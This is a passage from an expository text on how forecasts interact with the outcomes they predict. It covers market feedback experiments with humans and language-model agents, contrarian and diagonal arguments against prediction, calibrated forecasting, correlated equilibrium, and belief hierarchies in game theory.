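| Price when all forecast 50 | 69.52 | 50.48 |
| Price when all then forecast that price | 50.93 | 50.93 |

After two steps, the price in both markets is 50.93. With naive forecasters, the price in both markets would approach 60 slowly, closing about 5% of the gap each period, but with negative feedback it would alternate between above and below 60.

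In the market with negative feedback, prices swung widely for a few periods and in most groups settled near 60 before the tenth. With positive feedback, members of a group agreed with one another almost at once, but in most groups the price drifted slowly up and down around 60, and in two groups it mostly stayed above 60. Heemeijer and colleagues found that the price's typical distance from 60 was significantly smaller with negative feedback in 44 of the 48 periods from the third onward.

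### Why negative feedback brought prices to 60

Participants in the two kinds of market learned opposite lessons in the first two periods. If everyone forecasts 50, the price under negative feedback is 69.52 and each participant earns nothing. Under positive feedback the price is 50.48 and each earns 1,294 of the 1,300 points. People in the negative markets therefore had a strong reason to give up naive forecasting, and most had done so by the third period. In the positive markets, people could earn nearly the maximum even when everyone's forecasts were far from 60.

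Knowing the fixed point would not have helped much in the positive markets. Suppose five people forecast 50 and the sixth knows the pricing rule and their forecasts. With positive feedback, her best forecast is 50.6. If she forecasts the fixed point of 60 instead, the price is 52.1 and she earns nothing. With negative feedback, her best forecast is 66.8, which raises the group's mean and so moves the price towards 60. One well-informed person therefore offsets the others' error with negative feedback but follows it with positive feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Haltiwanger and Waldman, who showed that rational agents do best to imitate irrational ones when agents benefit from acting alike.

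Participants also settled on different forecasting rules in the two kinds of market. Of the 78 participants, 40 used a rule that can be described as a weighted average of 60, the last price and their own last forecast, plus a multiple of the last price change. In the negative markets, forecasts typically lay between the last price and 60, and people ignored trends. In the positive markets, people gave no weight to 60 and extrapolated the trend, adding on average 0.67 of the last price change.

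Trend-following can turn a slow approach into a cycle. If everyone forecasts the last price plus all of the last change, the positive rule produces waves about 29 periods long that lose half their height in each cycle. Participants added an average of only 0.67 of the last change, which would make such waves die out within a couple of dozen periods, so stronger trend-followers or occasional mistakes probably kept the longest swings going. In the negative market, full trend-following would make the price error more than double every period, and nobody would keep using it for long.

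Both markets are expectationally stable, because s is below 1 in each (20/21 with positive feedback and −20/21 with negative feedback). But the speed of learning depends on 1 − s, which is 41 times as large with negative feedback. Forecasters who start at 50 and predict the average of past prices would forecast 59.8 by the second period with negative feedback, but only 51.5 by the fiftieth with positive feedback. A guarantee that learning eventually converges therefore does little to predict what people do in 50 periods.

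The experiment partly supports rational expectations in the cobweb market, where feedback is negative, and counts against them in the asset market, where it is positive. Heemeijer and colleagues tested whether prices, after the opening periods, looked like random noise around 60. Tests of the average price rejected this 7% of the time with negative feedback and 98.5% of the time with positive feedback. Tests of the variance rejected it 61.6% and 98.2% of the time, respectively. The tests reused overlapping stretches of the same price series, so they are far from independent, but rational expectations clearly predicted the average price in the negative-feedback markets better than they predicted price fluctuations there.

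Muth's averaging argument also fails in the positive markets, because nearly everyone made errors in the same direction and so the errors didn't cancel. In all seven markets, forecasts changed by more from period to period than prices did, and only two people in those groups underreacted to price changes.

### Weaker feedback and artificial participants

The strength of feedback matters as well as its sign. In a number guessing game, players try to guess a fixed fraction, often two-thirds, of the group's average guess. This is also positive feedback, yet repeated play usually converges quickly. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, ran several new versions to find out why, and concluded that feedback strength was essential. This fits the arithmetic of naive forecasting, in which 13% of the original gap remains after five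 rounds with a slope of 2/3, compared with 78% with a slope of 20/21. Sonnemans and Tuinstra suggest that strong feedback resembles a highly speculative market, and weaker feedback one in which investors care more about dividends.

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the Amsterdam experiment with language models in place of people. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 received nearly the original instructions. In each of 50 periods, they gave a short explanation and then forecast the price. With negative feedback, the GPT-4 markets settled near 60 in 10 to 15 periods and the GPT-3.5 markets in about 25. With positive feedback, the GPT-4 markets settled slightly above 60, while the GPT-3.5 markets had long bubbles. Like people, both models followed trends only when feedback was positive, but their forecasting rules varied less than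 people's.

This match depended on how many of its own earlier explanations each agent could reread, which the experimenters set. When GPT-4 could reread only one, it failed to converge in either market. The agents' explanations also did not reliably match their forecasts. One GPT-3.5 bubble stopped growing when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 even though it wrote that it expected the price to rise further, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attributed to randomness in the model's output. They ran the experiment in March and April 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

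*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. The two results are compatible because its agents had a different and harder task, managing portfolios and forecasting prices up to ten periods ahead. Neither result gives much reason to replace human participants with language models in a market that nobody has yet tried with people.

### Small groups and artificial markets

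Members of a group influence one another's forecasts through the price, so the Amsterdam experiment provides 13 independent observations rather than 78. The two kinds of market differ enough that the contrast is still clear with so few observations, but estimates of how often positive feedback leads to lasting swings can only be rough.

Each of the six forecasters has a sixth of the influence on the price, far more than almost anyone has in a real market. Several participants admitted to typing errors. A single bad forecast had little lasting effect in the negative-feedback markets, but in one positive-feedback market it set off swings that took many periods to settle. In a market of thousands, one person's error would hardly matter. Trend-following would persist in a larger market, though, because nearly everyone in the positive-feedback markets did it.

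The more serious objection is that participants could not trade. Muth expected forecasts to be rational because anyone with a better forecast could profit from it. In the experiment, a participant who foresaw a fall five periods ahead could not sell in advance, and she was paid only for predicting the next price. Heemeijer and colleagues acknowledge that their asset market lacks the usual pressure against predictable price movements. The experiment therefore shows how forecasts affect prices when speculators cannot correct them.

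Whether speculators would correct them depends on how the speculators forecast. When Muth added storage to his model, speculators with rational expectations made prices steadier, because they bought when the crop was plentiful and sold when it was scarce. But storage also makes today's price rise with the price speculators expect tomorrow, which is positive feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues suggest that such speculative demand may be why some long-established commodity markets still fluctuate, even though the cobweb groups in their laboratory settled down within ten periods.

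## Outcomes chosen to contradict the forecast

In the cobweb market, a higher forecast lowers the price, but a forecast of €60 still comes true. A contrarian can make every forecast false. Suppose a woman has to turn left or right, hears which way a forecaster expects her to turn, and turns the other way. A forecast of "left" produces a right turn and "right" produces a left turn, so the feedback map F has no fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply, because it requires reactions that vary continuously, and she has no options between left and right.

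### Contrarians with and without minds

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, a predicting machine could not predict all of its own future states. In a 2010 paper on the puzzle, Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a future that the past and the laws of nature fix from one that something inside the universe could predict, and they credit Popper with a similar distinction.

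Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, applied the point to choices in 1960. Suppose a person's brain is as mechanical as clockwork and an observer can calculate what she will choose. If the observer shows her the calculation and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the calculation was based on. The observer might find a fixed point, a description that would be correct if she believed it. But that description could be wrong if she rejected it, so MacKay held that she would not be mistaken to reject it.

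In both MacKay's case and the left-or-right example, the person sees the forecast. Michael Scriven tried to do without this condition in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), where the contrarian has the same data and the same laws as the predictor. She works out what he will predict and then does the opposite, so keeping the forecast secret doesn't stop her from contradicting it. Scriven concluded that her behaviour is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows.

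David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on human unpredictability* (1966) that the argument requires the predictor to have enough time to finish his calculation and the contrarian to finish hers. But the time each needs depends on how long the other takes. Suppose he must follow her whole calculation and then take one more step, and she must do the same with his. If he takes P steps and she takes C, then P must be at least C + 1 and C at least P + 1, which is impossible. If she runs out of time, she acts without knowing his forecast, and he may well get it right. If he runs out, he has made no forecast for her to falsify. Either way, Scriven has not described a predictor who had everything he needed and still failed.

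The reply works against Scriven's version but not against the simpler one, in which the forecaster has to announce his forecast. In that version the contrarian hears the forecast instead of having to calculate it, so extra computing power doesn't help the forecaster.

A contrarian doesn't need a mind. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light if someone enters the prediction "green", and a green light if someone enters "red". Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device. Anyone who can wire a switch can build one, and one line of code can do the same thing. People can recognise predictions in many more forms than the box can, and can decide when to defy them. But defiance by itself is not evidence of free will, or even of thought. Scriven had already allowed that "a suitable robot" could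 play the contrarian's part.

### Why determinism survives

The lamp looks like a problem for determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle, and the laws that particles obey, and could calculate the whole future. If this intelligence had to type its forecast into the lamp, the forecast would apparently have to be both right and wrong.

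But the lamp is deterministic. An onlooker who sees someone else type "green" can predict with certainty that it will flash red. She fails only when she has to enter her own prediction, because her prediction is then one of the causes of the flash. Ismael notes that to calculate the colour, the onlooker would first have to predict her own prediction, and the result would change that prediction. The problem disappears if she keeps her prediction in a sealed envelope, because the device then has no access to it.

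Ismael also argues that nothing inside the universe could have the knowledge Laplace described. In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if the list is complete, since an unlisted object could always interfere. In special relativity, an event tomorrow can depend on signals that are too far away to have reached anyone here today. Laplace's intelligence would have to be outside the universe, so it could not type a forecast into a lamp.

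This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist, but even if it did, it couldn't correctly announce the lamp's colour. Suppose a small simulated world contains only a forecasting program and a lamp, and the program has a complete description of that world, including its own code. If it announces a colour, the lamp flashes the other one. If it first tries to simulate the whole world, including its own simulation, it may never announce anything. The program's announcement can be false even though determinism implies that its behaviour is fixed in advance.

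### The diagonal argument

A forecaster can fail just as badly against a sequence that never reacts to her at all. Take any computable predictor p, meaning a program that reads a finite string of 0s and 1s and always returns 0 or 1 as its guess for the next symbol. There is a computable sequence, one that some other program can print symbol by symbol, on which p is wrong every time. To construct it:

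1. Run p on the empty string and let x₁ be the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on x₁ and let x₂ be the opposite of its new guess.
3. Continue in the same way, so that xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ).

Because p always returns a guess, every step of the construction finishes, and a program can carry it out. Each symbol is the opposite of p's guess, so p is never right.

For example, suppose p guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if they are tied. It first guesses 0, so x₁ is 1. It then guesses 1, so x₂ is 0. The symbols are now tied, so it guesses 0 and x₃ is 1. The resulting sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, is easy to continue, but p gets every symbol wrong. A program that guesses the opposite of the last symbol would be right from the second symbol on, though it would also be wrong every time on a sequence built to contradict its own guesses.

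This is a diagonal argument. The same method proves that no program can list every computable function that returns a whole number for every whole number it receives. Suppose a program could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃, …. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable, but it would differ from the first function at 1, from the second at 2 and so on, so it could not be on the list. The argument is called diagonal because, in a table with one row for each function and one column for each input, g is made by adding 1 to the entries on the diagonal.

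Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of inductive inference that would suit every case. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces the argument to a conflict between two requirements. A universal predictor should eventually predict every computable sequence correctly, and it should itself be computable. No predictor can meet both requirements, even if it gives probabilities instead of guesses. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that takes, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor has given a probability of at most 1/2, so the forecasts never converge to the truth. Solomonoff's mixture over all computable hypotheses meets the first requirement, so it cannot be computable.

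Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses the same construction to show that powerful predictors must be complicated. The program that prints the bad sequence is p plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. This means that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more errors after some point. To learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can print, a predictor must therefore be at least about n bits long. Legg also shows that predictors only slightly longer than n bits can do this, given unlimited time and data.

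There is no obvious reason why a natural process would produce a sequence tailored to one predictor. Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, suspects that natural examples exist, because Gödel first proved his incompleteness theorem with an artificial self-referential statement and mathematicians later found natural ones. This analogy is not evidence about the physical world. In a game, though, an opponent may have good reason to produce such a sequence. If Even plays matching pennies by a fixed computable rule and Odd knows the rule, Odd wins every round by playing Even's diagonal sequence.

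Odd needs slightly more computing time than Even to do this. If Even also tries to run Odd's rule, they are back in the situation that Lewis and Richardson described. Neither may ever finish unless both can consult something like a reflective oracle, which answers questions about such programs partly at random.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The diagonal argument applies to predictors that are computer programs, but David Wolpert proved a limit that applies to any machine, including kinds more powerful than a computer. He set out the theory in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and simplified it in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

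Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- X, the setup function, gives the state in which someone sets up the device, including the question it has to answer.
- Y, the conclusion function, gives the device's answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

Let Γ be some feature of the universe, such as tomorrow's weather, that can take at least two values. The device infers Γ if for every value γ there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". In symbols, in every history u with X(u) = x,

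Y(u) = 1 if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

No device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Will your answer be no?", but both yes and no would be wrong.

Wolpert proves that two devices cannot infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Suppose that two such devices, Alice and Bob, could each infer the other's answer.

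1. Alice then has a setup for the question "Is Bob's answer yes?". Whenever she is in it, her answer equals Bob's.
2. Bob has a setup for the question "Is Alice's answer no?". Whenever he is in it, his answer is the opposite of hers.
3. Because they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history their answers are both equal and opposite, which is impossible.

Alice has to match and Bob has to differ, exactly as in matching pennies when each player can respond to the other's current coin.

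The proof does not depend on how a device arrives at its answer. X and Y can be any functions, so the theorem would hold even for a machine that could solve problems no computer can solve, or send signals faster than light. It would also hold in a universe with a finite number of states. Wolpert attributes the results to the devices being part of the universe they make inferences about.

The theorem concerns guaranteed correctness in every history, so Alice and Bob might still each predict the other correctly nearly all the time. One of them might even infer the other perfectly, as long as the reverse is not also true. If the setups are linked, so that some pairs of questions never occur together, two devices can infer each other. The theorem is more striking because, under Wolpert's definition of inference, a correct answer counts even if the device reached it by accident.

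### Randomising against a hostile rainmaker

A forecaster who can't be right every time might settle for being calibrated. Suppose she announces a probability of rain each day for T days. Let n(d) be the number of days on which she announces d, and let r(d) be the fraction of those days on which it rains. Her calibration score is the average gap between the two:

K = Σ (n(d)/T) · |r(d) − d|,

where the sum is over all the forecasts she uses. Perfect calibration gives a score of zero.

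Now suppose that it rains exactly when her forecast is below 1/2. Forecasts below 1/2 are then wrong by more than 1/2 because it rains, and all the others are wrong by at least 1/2 because it stays dry. Her calibration score can therefore never be less than 1/2. This argument, which goes back to Philip Dawid (1982) and David Oakes (1985), applies to any deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose past observations determine her next forecast.

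Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that randomising solves the problem. A forecaster who picks each forecast partly by chance can be calibrated in the long run against any opponent who doesn't see the draw, even if the opponent knows her method and remembers everything that has happened. Their paper circulated as a technical report in 1991 and appeared in print in 1998. Several journals rejected it because the result "cannot be true", according to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022).

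Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather.

1. Allow only N evenly spaced forecasts, 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on, so that every probability is within 1/(2N) of an allowed forecast.
2. Suppose that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. She then knows the probability of rain each day and can announce the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to her score. Chance variation in the weather adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is no more than 1/(2N) if T is at least N³. Her expected score is therefore at most 1/N.
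3. The game has finitely many days and choices, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if she can keep her expected score to 1/N against any strategy she knows, she also has a single randomised strategy that does so against every strategy, without knowing which one she faces.

With ten allowed forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected score of at most 0.1. Having a good reply to each opposing strategy doesn't normally mean that one strategy is good against all of them. The minimax theorem makes this inference valid here, but only because the game is finite and the players can randomise. In matching pennies without randomising, Even has a winning reply to each of Odd's choices, but no single choice by Even wins against both.

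The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but does not construct one. Foster and Hart (2021) give a simple one in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. For each allowed forecast, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days on which she used that forecast minus the number it implied. If some forecast has a gap of zero, she uses it. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

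Suppose the forecaster has forecast 0.4 on ten days, of which six were rainy, and 0.5 on twenty days, of which seven were rainy. The gaps between the actual number of rainy days and the number her forecasts implied are 6 − 4 = 2 and 7 − 10 = −3, so she next chooses 0.4 with probability 3/5 and 0.5 with probability 2/5. She does this to keep the sum of the squared gaps from growing quickly. If she always chose 0.4, a rainy day would add 2.76 to the sum, and if she always chose 0.5, a dry day would add 3.25. With the random choice, the expected increase is only 0.56 if the rainmaker makes it rain and 0.44 if the rainmaker keeps it dry.

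The forecaster must keep the draw secret until the rainmaker has chosen the weather. A rainmaker who saw the draw first could again make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 1/2.

Foster and Hart also show that the forecaster doesn't need secrecy if the test is weakened. Their "continuous calibration" groups nearby forecasts together instead of treating 0.499 and 0.5 as unrelated. Suppose the forecaster alternates between those two numbers while the rainmaker keeps to his rule. It rains on every day with a forecast of 0.499 and on none with a forecast of 0.5, so her score on the ordinary calibration test is very poor. But when the two forecasts are pooled, it rains on half the days and her average forecast is almost exactly a half. Deterministic forecasts can always pass this weaker test, even if the rainmaker sees them first. The proof again uses a fixed point, which exists because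 grouping nearby forecasts removes the jump at 1/2.

### What a calibrated record leaves out

A forecaster can pass the calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. If it rains every other day, forecasting a 1/2 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but it misses a pattern that would allow perfect predictions. Foster and Hart's procedure only corrects the forecaster's past record, without using clouds or air pressure, and they suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name for it.

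This also explains why randomising doesn't contradict the diagonal argument. Legg notes that one can build a sequence against a randomising predictor by always choosing the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, which keeps the predictor's success rate at about one half or below. A calibrated forecaster would do no better at guessing the next symbol, but she would avoid claiming more confidence than her record justified.

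Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. A traveller who wants to carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 70% can apply that rule in any city with a calibrated forecaster, without studying the forecaster's habits. But a good calibration record is poor evidence of expertise because it is easy to obtain. Measures such as the Brier score are a better test because they also reward forecasters for distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

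### Calibrated players and correlated equilibrium

In a repeated game, each player chooses actions that the others are trying to forecast. Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that if every player makes calibrated forecasts of what the others will do and plays a best response to those forecasts, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. Imagine that a mediator draws a combination from it and privately tells each player only her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying, given what her instruction tells her about the others. For each player, each action a that she might be told to take and each alternative b, this requires

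Σ P(a, s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where s runs over the possible actions of the other players, P is the distribution and u is her payoff.

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing with a traffic light at the same time. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they crash and get −10 each. The light shows green to one of them at random and red to the other. A driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so she does best to wait. A driver who sees green knows that the other will wait, so she does best to go. Each gets 1/2 on average. Drivers who choose independently can't both average 1/2, because if each sometimes goes, they sometimes crash. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each goes with probability 1/11 and gets zero on average.

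Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which a player's instruction tells her nothing about the others' instructions. Calibrated players need no mediator, because their shared history can coordinate them instead. On the days when a player makes a particular forecast, the others' actions match it on average, so her best response to the forecast is also a best response to what they did on those days. Over all the days on which she chose action a, she therefore could not have gained on average by choosing b on all of them, which is the condition in the formula. In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so all four combinations of coins occur about equally often in the long run.

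In many other games the set is larger, and play might not settle at any one point in it. Foster and Hart get closer to Nash equilibrium with continuously calibrated forecasts. These forecasts are deterministic, so players who use the same procedure and see the same history make the same forecast. When they respond to it, their play is approximately a Nash equilibrium in most periods. However, the procedure has to solve a fixed-point problem every period, which is harder than the minimax calculation used for ordinary calibration.

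Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's behaviour can depend on her own payoffs and on what everyone has done, but not on the other players' payoffs. In 2003 they proved that when players adjust their strategies smoothly and deterministically in response to current play, no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. Matching pennies illustrates the difficulty, because a larger prize for Even changes Odd's equilibrium behaviour, but under an uncoupled rule Odd's behaviour can't depend directly on that prize.

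Randomising helps here too. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell gave an uncoupled rule that eventually reaches a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. If no player changed action between the last two periods and a player's own action was a best response, she repeats it. Otherwise she picks an action at random. The rule is closer to blind search than to prediction, and it can be very slow. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations to search, and every additional player doubles the number.

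## Two agents who each predict the other

In one story, Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform and assumes Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If the two men get out at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

Oskar Morgenstern used this chase in his 1928 book on economic forecasting. Dover is the obvious choice for Holmes, because the boat leaves from there. But Moriarty can work that out and go to Dover, so Holmes should get out at Canterbury. Moriarty can work that out too and get out there, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. Each time Holmes allows for one more step in Moriarty's reasoning, his own choice reverses, and the steps never end.

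Two programs can get stuck in the same way. Suppose Holmes's program simulates Moriarty's to find out which station it will pick, and then picks the other, while Moriarty's simulates Holmes's and picks the same station as Holmes's. To simulate Moriarty's program, Holmes's has to simulate Moriarty's simulation of Holmes's, and so on, so neither program ever returns an answer. Two drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road, and don't care which side, have no conflict, but their programs would also run forever if they simulated each other.

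### How equilibrium stops the regress

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved the chase as a game. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) retells the episode. The table shows Moriarty's payoffs. Holmes's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

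The zero is for a draw, in which Holmes has dodged Moriarty but not yet left the country. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p, his expected payoff is 100p − 50(1 − p) when Holmes goes to Dover and 100(1 − p) when Holmes gets out at Canterbury. The two are equal at p = 0.6. The same calculation for Holmes gives a probability of 0.4 for Dover, so the men meet with probability 0.48. In the story, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past. This is the most likely single outcome in equilibrium, with probability 0.36.

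An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither man would want to change if he expected the other's. Solving for it directly ends the regress, much as a pollster can solve p = F(p) without trial and error. But this doesn't explain why either man should expect the other to use his equilibrium strategy. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover with probability 0.6, both stations are equally dangerous, so Holmes has no reason to choose Dover with probability 0.4 rather than 0 or 1.

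In a game of pure conflict, caution gives Holmes a reason to choose Dover with probability 0.4. Doing so keeps his expected loss to 40 whatever Moriarty does, so he doesn't need a forecast. The two drivers do need one, but "both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria, and neither driver can tell from the payoffs which one the other expects.

In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that two players' expectations about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects. The players still need some way to learn each other's expectations. They might do so from repeated play, though each would then be learning about an opponent who was also learning.

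### Beliefs about beliefs

Holmes has a belief about where Moriarty will go, a belief about what Moriarty believes about Holmes, a belief about what Moriarty believes that Holmes believes, and so on. Game theorists call the whole infinite list a belief hierarchy. Nobody could write one out in full, but in 1967 John Harsanyi found a way to describe it briefly. He gave each player a set of possible types. A type specifies a player's beliefs about the other player's action and type together. The chase needs only two types for each man:

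| Type | What he is certain of | His best choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes, H₁** | Moriarty is M₁ and will stop at Canterbury | Dover |
| **Moriarty, M₁** | Holmes is H₂ and will get out at Canterbury | Canterbury |
| **Holmes, H₂** | Moriarty is M₂ and will go to Dover | Canterbury |
| **Moriarty, M₂** | Holmes is H₁ and will go to Dover | Dover |

Suppose Holmes is H₁, so he expects Moriarty at Canterbury. Since he is certain that Moriarty is M₁, he is certain that Moriarty expects him at Canterbury. M₁ is certain that Holmes is H₂, so H₁ is certain that Moriarty thinks Holmes expects him at Dover. The next step leads to M₂ and the one after that back to H₁, so four lines describe beliefs of every order.

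Every type in the table makes his best choice, is certain that the other does too, is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end. But whenever two of these types meet, exactly one is wrong about where the other is going. If H₂ meets M₂, as in the story, Holmes is right and Moriarty is wrong. So rationality and any number of levels of belief in rationality don't lead to equilibrium in this game. The players would also have to be right about each other's expectations.

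A type's beliefs can also be uncertain. In an example from Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2007), a player is certain that her opponent thinks her two actions are equally likely. Siniscalchi stresses that a type's beliefs must connect the opponent's actions with the opponent's beliefs. If Holmes had one belief about where Moriarty would go and a separate one about what Moriarty expected, nobody could tell whether Holmes thought Moriarty was acting sensibly.

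A small table leaves out most of the beliefs that the two men might hold, so an analyst who starts from one might rule out possibilities without noticing. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved that there is a type space that contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree, so that Holmes doesn't give Dover a probability of 0.6 in his first-order beliefs and 0.7 in his second-order ones. Each player must also be certain that the other is coherent, that the other is certain of the same about him, and so on. Every hierarchy in a type space of Harsanyi's kind meets these conditions.

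This universal type space contains every smaller one, including the table above. Let S be the set of stations, T_H and T_M the sets of all Holmes's and Moriarty's types, and Δ(X) the set of probability distributions over X. Then

T_H ≅ Δ(S × T_M) and T_M ≅ Δ(S × T_H),

where ≅ means that the members of the two sets correspond one to one. Each of Holmes's types is a belief about Moriarty's station and type, and every such belief belongs to one of Holmes's types. The definitions are circular, but sets that satisfy both of them exist, so the circularity does no harm.

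Mertens and Zamir assumed that the space of basic uncertainty is compact, a technical condition that any finite list of actions meets. According to Siniscalchi, later work replaced this condition with different ones, and in 1998 Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet built, without any topological assumptions, a type space that contains all others.

### A belief that no one can hold

The beliefs of Mertens and Zamir's players are probabilities. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), Brandenburger and Keisler studied players who instead consider some things possible and rule others out, and found that no model could contain all their beliefs.

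In their models, Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible. She believes a statement about Bob if it is true in all the states she considers possible, and she assumes it if she considers possible exactly the states in which it is true. A player's assumption is therefore their strongest belief, which implies all their others. If all Ann knows is that Bob is at home or at work, she believes that he is at home, at work or abroad, but she assumes only that he is at home or at work.

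A model is complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player is true in some state, the other player has a state in which she assumes it. Counting shows that no model can be complete for a language that can describe every set of states. If Ann has three states, they form seven non-empty sets, so Bob needs at least seven states to assume each of them. His seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least 127 states, and the numbers never balance. Cantor's theorem extends this to infinite sets. But an ordinary language can describe only some sets of states, and for such a language counting isn't enough. The stronger result uses this sentence:

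> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- Suppose she does. She thinks that Bob assumes exactly this about her, so in her view his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong.
- Suppose she doesn't. She still thinks Bob assumes that she does, so in her view his assumption is wrong. She therefore does believe that it is wrong.

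Both answers lead to a contradiction, so Ann can't hold the belief the sentence describes. In the formal proof, Brandenburger and Keisler replace "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" with a condition D on Ann's state. D holds if, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible, Bob rules out her own state. They show that every model has a gap at one of a short list of statements, which includes D and some that sound innocent, such as "Bob rules out nothing".

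The theorem rules out a complete model for any language that can express the whole list. First-order logic is one such language, since it has "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" and can express which states a player in a given state considers possible. There is also no complete model for a language with "assumes" but without "believes". Complete models do exist for languages that have both but lack "not", at least when each player has finitely or countably many strategies. In such a language the players can deny D but can't state it. The difficulty also disappears if players need only be able to believe each statement, not assume it, or if only one of the two players has to be able to assume everything about the other.

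Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain why "not" makes the difference. Let q be the statement that Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her own state possible. Let O be any operation that turns one statement into another. If Ann can believe that Bob assumes O(q), then in that state q is true exactly when O(q) is true, so q is a fixed point of O. Negation has no fixed point, because no statement is true exactly when it is false. It swaps true and false, just as the contrarian answers a forecast of "left" with "right" and a forecast of "right" with "left". An operation without negation never turns a statement from true to false when the statement's parts become true, so it has a fixed point, just as a feedback map that only rises has one even if it jumps.

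*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) compares the paradox with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it", which may be true but which the speaker cannot sensibly believe. Bob can assume D, but whenever he does, Ann doesn't believe that he does.

The result doesn't contradict Mertens and Zamir, whose players form beliefs only about a restricted family of events. Brandenburger and Keisler attribute the existence proofs in this field to restrictions of that kind. The result also doesn't prevent anyone from modelling a particular game, because a model can contain all the beliefs that matter in that game without containing every belief. But general arguments that need a complete model, including two attempts to justify backward induction (solving a game by starting from its last move), have to use models that limit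 what the players can think about.

### Reasoning that stops after a few steps

Real people don't continue this reasoning forever. Economists measure how many steps they take with the number guessing game. In the usual version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, they average 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is about 22. The next steps give about 15 and 10, and step k gives 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

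The reasoning settles down here because each step moves the guess by less than the one before, whereas Holmes's choice keeps reversing. The result doesn't depend on starting from 50. The average can't exceed 100, so no one should guess above 67. If everyone sees this, no one should guess above 44, and so on down to zero, which is the only Nash equilibrium. In this game, players will all guess zero if they are rational, believe the others are rational, believe the others believe this, and so on without end.

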